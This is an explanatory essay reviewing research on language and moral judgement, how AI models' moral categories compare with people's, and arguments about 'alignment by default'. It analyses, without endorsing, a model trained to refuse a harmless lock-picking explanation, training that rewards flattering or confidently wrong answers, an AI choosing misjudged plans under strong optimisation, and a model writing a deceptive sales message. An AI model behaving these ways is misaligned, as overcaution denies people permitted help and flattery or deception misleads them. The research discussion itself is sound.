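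Their own experiment only partly supports this account. They asked 103 native speakers of Chagga in Tanzania to judge a man who sacrificed one villager to save five. Those who heard the story in Swahili rated him as more moral, by just over one point on a ten-point scale. The account also predicts a larger difference when the harm is direct. The experiment did not reliably find one, though its sample was small for detecting this. Since no participant was a native Swahili speaker, the experiment can't rule out that Swahili itself made the difference.

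### Grammar, saving and social attitudes

Some social scientists make much bigger claims about language and values. In the best-known example, the economist Keith Chen argued that grammar affects how much people save. English speakers normally have to mark the future, as in "it will rain tomorrow", while German speakers can say "it rains tomorrow". Chen proposed that marking the future makes it feel more distant, so people save less for it. Others have linked grammatical gender to sexism, and polite forms of "you", such as French *vous*, to less egalitarian attitudes.

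In *Language, Thought, and Reality*, the political scientist Thomas Pepinsky summarises his 2022 critique of this research. Comparisons between countries are the weakest evidence, because communities that speak different languages also differ in history, religion, wealth and much else that could affect saving.

Large surveys can adjust for some of these differences, but they can also make chance differences between languages look like effects of grammar. Suppose a survey asks 1,000 speakers of each of 20 languages whether they saved money this year. Ten of the languages mark the future and ten don't. Suppose also that grammar has no effect, but the share of savers typically varies by about 10 percentage points from one language community to the next for other reasons. Chance alone will then typically produce a gap of about 4.5 points between the two groups of languages. The survey effectively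 has only 20 data points about grammar, one per language. An analyst who treats the 20,000 people as independent would expect chance to produce a gap of only about 0.7 points, so the larger gap would look like overwhelming evidence that grammar affects saving.

Pepinsky shows that the standard methods easily produce false findings of absurd language effects. When he reanalysed Chen's data and properly accounted for uncertainty, the evidence no longer supported a link between language and saving.

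Experiments avoid some of these problems by randomly assigning which language a bilingual person uses. But Pepinsky points out that two languages never differ in just one way. One experiment compared Russian, which marks the future, with Estonian, which doesn't. Estonian also has far more grammatical cases and no gendered pronouns, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered. Studies of the footbridge dilemma avoid this problem by using each language as the native language for some participants and the foreign language for others. That works for testing the effect of using a foreign language, but not the effect of a grammatical feature, because the feature is part of the language whoever speaks it.

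Pepinsky also argues that such claims are dangerous because colonial governments used similar ideas to portray some peoples as primitive. That danger is a reason to demand good evidence, but it doesn't affect whether the claims are true. His reanalysis leaves the claim about saving without good support, though a small effect could still exist.

### Where a concept applies and how much it matters

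Two people can disagree about a moral case because they draw the boundary of a concept in different places or because they give the concept different weight. In an invented example, a comedian insults a man in the audience and everyone else laughs. Ana, Ben and Cara each value the laughter at 5 and think the joke is acceptable if the harm counts for less than that. They agree that a slap does two units of harm. Ben and Cara think an insult does one unit, while Ana doesn't count hurt feelings as harm at all.

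| Person | Is an insult harm? | Weight per unit of harm | Cost of the insult | Cost of a slap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | No | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Ben | Yes | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Cara | Yes | 10 | 10 | 20 |

Ana and Ben both accept the insult, so asking only about insults wouldn't reveal how they differ. Asking about a slap for the same laugh would, because Ana objects to the slap and Ben doesn't. Ana disagrees with Cara about what counts as harm, while Ben disagrees with Cara about how much harm matters. Evidence that insults cause lasting distress might therefore change Ana's mind but would do little to change Ben's. Telling Ana to take harm more seriously wouldn't change how she treats insults, and the same would be true of an AI that drew the boundary of harm where she does.

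Chinese and Western people differ mostly in which acts they call "immoral", since both groups consider killing wrong and extremely harmful. The foreign-language effect looks more like a change in how much importance people give to the same facts. A Spanish speaker who reads the footbridge dilemma in English presumably still thinks that pushing the man would kill him, but gives that less weight.

Insulting people was among the ten most common Chinese examples of *bu daode*, but not among the top 20 American examples of "immoral" behaviour. Americans may not consider insults immoral, or they may consider them too minor to mention. Asking them directly would help, but some would probably say that an insult is "a bit" immoral, which could mean either that it is a borderline case or that it is clearly immoral but trivial.

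## Do language-trained AI systems draw moral categories as people do?

Researchers usually test a model's moral categories by asking it for verdicts, such as whether an act was wrong or whose life a car should spare. But a model and a person can reach the same verdicts with different category boundaries, so even perfect agreement would be only indirect evidence that their categories match.

### Moral judgements across languages

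Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, gave 19 models the same dilemmas in 107 languages. In each dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes fail and it must hit one of two groups, which differ in number, age, gender, fitness, social status or species. The researchers compared the models' choices with about 40 million choices that people around the world had made in an earlier online experiment.

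Each model's score measures how far it was from people on six percentages, such as how often it spared the young over the old. A score of 0 is a perfect match and 2.45 is the worst possible. Only three models, all versions of Meta's Llama 3, scored below 0.6, which is equivalent to being off by about 24 percentage points on all six. GPT-4o mini did badly because it made the same choice nearly every time on questions that divide people.

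The answers varied with the language. Llama 3.1 70B always spared people over animals in English, German and Chinese, but not in Georgian or Filipino. Widely spoken languages had no general advantage. On a scale where lower is better, the same model scored 0.58 in English, 0.38 in Chinese and 0.37 in Luxembourgish.

This result is less encouraging for speakers of smaller languages than it looks. A model that understood nothing and chose at random would spare each side half the time, so its choices would be close to people's on every question that divides them. The score therefore doesn't show whether a model reflects people's divided opinions or is guessing.

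Comparing verdicts case by case avoids this problem. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 open models, including versions of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, in six languages. One set of dilemmas needed no translation because speakers of each language had judged dilemmas in that language. The models' average F1 score, which is 1 when a model matches every human verdict, was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

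Weaker skill is the most likely reason for the lowest scores. If "permissible" and "not permissible" were equally common, a model that always gave the same answer would score about 0.33. The Hindi result therefore looks more like failure at the task than a different view of right and wrong. Human verdicts may also have been less consistent in some languages than in others.

Farid and colleagues also used a second model to sort the explanations that one model, Qwen3.5-27B, gave for its answers by ethical theory. Weighing consequences was the most common approach in five languages, and duty was the most common in Hindi. If the model had learned each community's moral outlook, its Chinese and English explanations should have differed more. But labels as broad as "utilitarian" can't show where a moral category ends. A more direct test would be to ask models in Chinese which of the 26 acts in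 Buchtel and colleagues' study, such as spitting in the street, are *bu daode*.

Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, separated the language a model reads from the language it reasons in. Nine models judged 847 stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,048 dilemmas adapted from a Chinese collection. They did so in all four combinations of English and Chinese. Switching the reasoning language changed the share of writers a model blamed by 7.2 percentage points on average, while switching the story's language changed it by 3.5. In one story, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents in English and sided with them in Chinese.

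This resembles a label effect, since the words a model writes while reasoning change its answer. However, the researchers got models to reason in Chinese with instructions such as "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese." A similar instruction had already made GPT-4's English answers to psychological tests resemble its Chinese ones. The instruction's cultural associations could therefore explain part of the effect.

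### Clear cases and difficult ones

Leading models match people well on short, clear examples. For *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues had people and models judge 500 English examples, such as whether an excuse was reasonable. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the majority of human judges 88% or 89% of the time. The human judges agreed with one another 88% of the time, though it is easier to match a majority than an individual. Questions about justice were harder for the models, which matched the majority 82% to 88% of the time.

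Most evaluations use cases like these. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and warn that the field focuses on whether models match human judgements in curated scenarios.

High agreement between models and people on clearly good or bad acts can be weak evidence that they draw moral categories alike. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, asked people and four models to rate 30 acts from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99. But people's average rating for every act was either above 2.3 or below −1.9, so giving all the good acts one score and all the bad acts another would also have produced a correlation of 0.99.

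The researchers then changed the meaning of each description by altering a few words, and a separate group of people rated the new versions. The table shows the average ratings for the original and new versions.

| Change | People | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to free wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.6 → −1.4 | 3.9 → 3.8 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.8 → 1.2 | −4.0 → −1.6 |
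| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame → shave him | −2.9 → 0.5 | −3.9 → −3.8 |

For the reworded acts, the correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64. Some of that drop was likely regardless of how the models answered, because people's new ratings were closer to the middle of the scale and varied more. GPT-4o mini's answers look more like misreadings than unusual moral judgments, and newer models may interpret such sentences correctly. Still, a model that condemns shaving a man has not applied the category "cruel" to that act as people do.

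In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models can pick out the morally important facts in a situation. They first asked 590 people to compare six models' answers to 12 published dilemmas with answers from members of the public. The models did as well as the public or better, even though the researchers had picked the best human answer to each dilemma. The researchers then wrote new scenarios that hid the morally important facts among irrelevant ones, and several models did significantly worse than people at identifying what mattered. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are no longer current, but the contrast shows how much easier the task was for them when the irrelevant facts had already been removed.

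People and models can disagree on contested moral questions because they weigh considerations differently. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two patients should receive a kidney. When one patient was better placed in every respect, models and people nearly always agreed. When the considerations conflicted, most models often chose differently from the majority of people. For instance, these models gave more weight to the years of life a transplant would add, while people gave more to time spent waiting. Two DeepSeek models always preferred the younger patient, even when that patient drank heavily and had a history of cancer.

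These models agree with people about which patient waiting for a transplant is older and which has waited longer, but they may differ more fundamentally about family. People favoured patients with more dependents, while Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured those with fewer, perhaps because it didn't count the effect on the family as a benefit of the transplant.

### Different reasons for the same verdict

The reasons people give for a moral verdict are some evidence of the categories behind it. In a study by Machidon and colleagues, participants who called an everyday act wrong also chose their reasons from ten principles, including harm, honesty, keeping promises and respect. If one judge picks harm and respect and another picks harm and honesty, they share one of the three principles picked, an overlap of 0.33. The average overlap between people and models was 0.35.

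The researchers conclude that models appeal to systematically different moral grounds than people do. But the overlap between two people was only 0.42, and the figure for overlap between people and models includes some weaker open models. The leading models agreed with one another much more, at 0.69, so they seem to explain wrongs more uniformly than people.

*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) found a clearer difference. People and five models read about a doctor who learns of fraudulent billing and either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. They rated the doctor's character and motives on six-point scales. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were when the doctor reported the fraud than when the doctor kept quiet.

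| Rating | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good character | +1.23 | +2.27 | +2.21 | +2.61 |
| Sense of duty | +2.55 | +3.62 | +4.95 | +3.93 |
| Wish to help others | −0.01 | +2.60 | +2.15 | +3.52 |
| Wish to harm a colleague | +0.66 | −0.15 | +0.49 | −0.38 |

People thought the whistleblowing doctor was a better and more dutiful person, but no more eager to help others and somewhat more hostile. All five models judged the doctor more eager to help. Measuring only judgments of character would have missed this difference, which could matter in a new case. For example, if the doctor stood to gain a colleague's job, people might change their minds about the doctor's character more readily than a model would.

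According to *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), models on average rate violations of care, fairness and liberty as worse than people do, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less bad, with the largest gap on loyalty. These ratings can't show whether the models consider some disloyal acts not wrong at all or only treat them as minor wrongs.

A high correlation between AI and human ratings is not enough to show that AI systems draw moral categories as people do. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes research in which two OpenAI models' ratings correlated strongly with those of 940 people but clearly differed from them on 52 of 60 situations.

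### How feedback can redefine "harmful"

Predicting text teaches a model how people in general use the word "harmful". Later training can teach it a narrower or broader use. Developers write rules about what a model should refuse, and people or other models compare pairs of answers. In a common method, a separate program learns a score for each answer so that

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

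The developers then adjust the model towards answers with high scores.

Most people wouldn't call it harmful to explain lock picking to a tenant who is locked out. But suppose an AI company's rules do, so its raters prefer a refusal nine times out of ten. A program trained to predict their choices would score the refusal about 2.2 points above the explanation, since 1 / (1 + e^−2.2) is about 0.9. The gap would be the same if the raters truly feared a burglary, because the program receives only their choices. After enough such examples, a language model trained on these scores treats the tenant's question as harmful.

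If the rules and raters use English, the model first learns the new boundary of "harmful" in English. The boundary may spread to words for "harmful" in other languages, because multilingual models share many of their representations across languages. A German or Hindi speaker would then encounter a definition that came from neither their own language nor ordinary English. If the boundary doesn't spread, the model might refuse a request in one language and accept it in another.

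*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most did not define values, relying heavily on preferences instead. It also describes a shift in training from human raters to synthetic data and models that act as judges. A model that judges another model's answers may pass on a definition of "harmful" that it learned from an earlier set of rules.

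Dickerson and colleagues' kidney experiment is direct evidence that later training can change moral judgements. They further trained four open models on 3,960 choices that people had made between patients. The share of new human choices that Qwen-3-14B predicted correctly rose from 58% to 77%, and its preferences about patients' drinking moved closer to people's. A simple decision tree trained on the same choices reached 78%, so the improvement doesn't require a deeper understanding of fairness. When the researchers added a coin toss as an option, the trained models learned to use it, but mostly in cases where people had chosen between the patients.

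Training a model to refuse questions can make its answers less like people's. Jin and colleagues found that newer models often declined to choose between lives, especially on sensitive subjects such as gender. When the researchers altered four open models to stop them refusing, the models' choices matched people's more closely.

Feedback training might also explain why models' answers are more lenient than people's. In the Reddit stories that Li and colleagues used, models' answers blamed the writer 40% of the time on average, compared with 54% for Reddit users. Raters tend to like answers that take their side, so feedback could teach models to favour the person asking, who in these stories is the writer. But the experiment didn't compare models before and after feedback training, so the cause is uncertain.

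Changing a model's answer doesn't necessarily erase the old concept. The model that refuses to help the tenant may still predict correctly that most people would see no harm in helping. It would then have two concepts, one for what people call harmful and one for what it should refuse.

### Alignment by default

If ordinary training already gives a model the human concept of what is good, getting the model to act on that concept might take little extra work. Wentworth set out this possibility in *Alignment By Default*, a post from 2020. The argument has three premises:

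1. Good predictors learn the things people value.
2. The learned concept is simple to point to inside the system.
3. Further training points to it and makes the system pursue it.

The case for the first premise is that people's values affect what they do, so a system that predicts people well must capture those values somehow. *Best arguments against the Natural Abstractions Hypothesis applying to human values?* applies this argument to language models. Stories, arguments and messages are full of betrayal, autonomy and fairness, and it is hard to imagine a simpler set of concepts that would predict such text as well. The agreement on clear cases supports this premise, though the reworded and cluttered cases show that the learned concepts can be unreliable.

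A system can learn about something without representing it in a way that is easy to find. A simulation of every molecule in a forest contains all the trees, but it doesn't mark where one tree ends. Neural networks, however, often have a neuron, or a direction in their activations, that responds to trees. Wentworth thought this happens because "tree" is a natural abstraction, and gave a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict would also develop a simple representation of human values.

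There is little direct evidence for this second premise, because the studies of moral judgement above measured answers, not internal representations. In the nearest result, adding the difference between "Good" and "Bad" to Llama-3's internal state changed the tone of its Spanish and Chinese writing. That shows a simple, shared direction for something like positive tone, which is much simpler than a representation of fairness or consent.

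Wentworth was much less confident about the third premise. He gave a 10–20% chance that training would lead a system to use the simple representation, if it exists. Multiplying the two estimates gives 7% to 14%, and his overall figure was about 10%. He put the long-term chance at perhaps half that, because the first aligned system would have to help align its successors.

### Inputs to values and the values themselves

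Wentworth later said that the post had failed to distinguish the inputs to human values from the values themselves. He endorses the claim that the inputs are natural abstractions. People care about things in the world, such as friends, forests and other people's pain, that an AI could also come to represent. He is agnostic about whether the values, meaning what people want for those things and how they trade them off, are natural too. He thinks niceness and cooperation are better candidates, but that they may be natural only in a world made up mainly of human minds.

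*Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) reports that three people who judged 100 everyday dilemmas agreed much more on what would benefit the person described than on which action was preferable. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement, they scored 0.92 on benefit and 0.32 to 0.36 on action. What benefits someone is an input to the decision about how to act. If people agree this closely on the input but not on the decision, an AI could learn the input accurately and still find no single human answer to learn for the decision.

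The narrower claim is more plausible but offers less support for alignment by default. A system that represents patients, pain and years of life still needs a way to decide which of two people should get a kidney. This method would have to come from a representation of how people weigh such things or from later training.

### What people say and what they value

A model that learns from text and ratings might learn what people say about values instead of what they value. For example, someone may praise honesty but reward flattery. Wentworth similarly argues that ratings are always a stand-in for what people want.

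Suppose raters usually prefer helpful answers but also like confident answers, even wrong ones. A concept of helpfulness might predict 90% of their choices, while a model of the raters' habits predicts 95%. With enough data, training favours the model of their habits. Wentworth's hopeful scenario needs ratings good enough to make the system use its concept of human values, but too noisy for it to learn the raters' habits. He says such ratings may not exist.

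One reply, from the discussion below his 2024 post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, is that a good predictor needs both concepts. People often try and fail to explain what they would want if they thought harder. A system could predict their attempts more easily if it represented what they were trying to describe, just as a teacher who knows the right answer to a sum can better predict students' mistakes. This is a good reason to expect the model to represent the values somewhere, but not to expect training to select them over the raters' habits.

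### Concepts that don't match ours

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for arguing that advanced AI would probably destroy humanity, expects such systems to use concepts very different from people's. According to Wentworth's post, if Yudkowsky is right, an instruction such as "keep people safe" might have no short, faithful translation into the system's concepts. The system could then protect something that fits its idea of "people" but not ours. In June 2024, Wentworth put the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about this at 10–20%.

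In a comment that appears to be his own, Yudkowsky predicts that an AI may well have a recognisable concept of electrons, because electrons don't depend on who is thinking about them. But what counts as "easy to understand" depends on the mind doing the understanding, and an AI that never experiences effort may have no similar concept. He puts human values among the concepts that depend on the mind using them.

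Other commenters reply that a system can learn such concepts from the outside, as a biologist can work out what frightens an animal without being frightened by it. This reply is convincing for systems that learn from human text and must keep predicting people, but weaker for a future system that learns mostly from its own experiments, which may have less need to keep human concepts accurate.

### Agreement that fails under strong optimisation

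An AI's concept can match people's on ordinary cases and still be dangerous to optimise for. Suppose an AI can choose among a million plans. A hundred are excellent, and it recognises all of them, but it also wrongly rates 1,000 others as excellent. It agrees with people about 99.9% of the plans, so a researcher who checks 100 at random will probably find no mistakes. But if the AI picks at random from the 1,100 plans it rates as excellent, it has a 91% chance of choosing one it has misjudged.

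*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* raises this worry about Claude Opus 3, an Anthropic model that some people think, based on its behaviour, learned a general concept of goodness. If the concept is only convergent, meaning that it holds under particular training conditions, the model could be genuinely good in ordinary use and still go wrong when someone relies on its idea of goodness to steer a powerful system.

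The reply is that this danger arises only if the system's concept differs from the human one. If the two match, searching harder finds plans that people would also call good. Wentworth considers this the main attraction of alignment by default, because a system with a basically correct model of human values could design its successor without making small errors worse. But he says there would be no sure way to tell whether alignment by default had worked. Agreement with people on familiar dilemmas wouldn't show that the system has the human concept, so people would have to judge the plans it rates highest.

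### Knowing what is good and caring about it

Even a perfect concept of goodness wouldn't make an AI good. A con artist, for example, needs to understand trust very well to exploit it. A commenter on the *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* post makes the same distinction about people, who understand both selfishness and altruism without being wholly selfish or altruistic. People use concepts to sort actions, but their instincts determine which actions they are moved to take.

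Of the three premises of alignment by default, the first two concern what a system represents, and only the third concerns what it pursues. In the 2024 discussion, one commenter expects AI systems to represent human values but sees little reason for the systems' own goals to resemble those values. Another commenter, apparently Wentworth, doesn't expect ordinary machine-learning training to point an AI reliably in any direction its builders choose. He hopes instead for methods that find a suitable concept inside a system and make it the target of the system's planning. These methods could work only if the system represents that concept.

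In most experiments on moral judgement, models give opinions about somebody else's conduct, which tests only their grasp of moral concepts. Kilov and colleagues note earlier evidence that models discuss these concepts better than they apply them in decisions. To test whether a model acts on a concept, researchers have to give it a task. A model may correctly describe a misleading sales message as a betrayal of trust, then write one when told to sell as much as possible.
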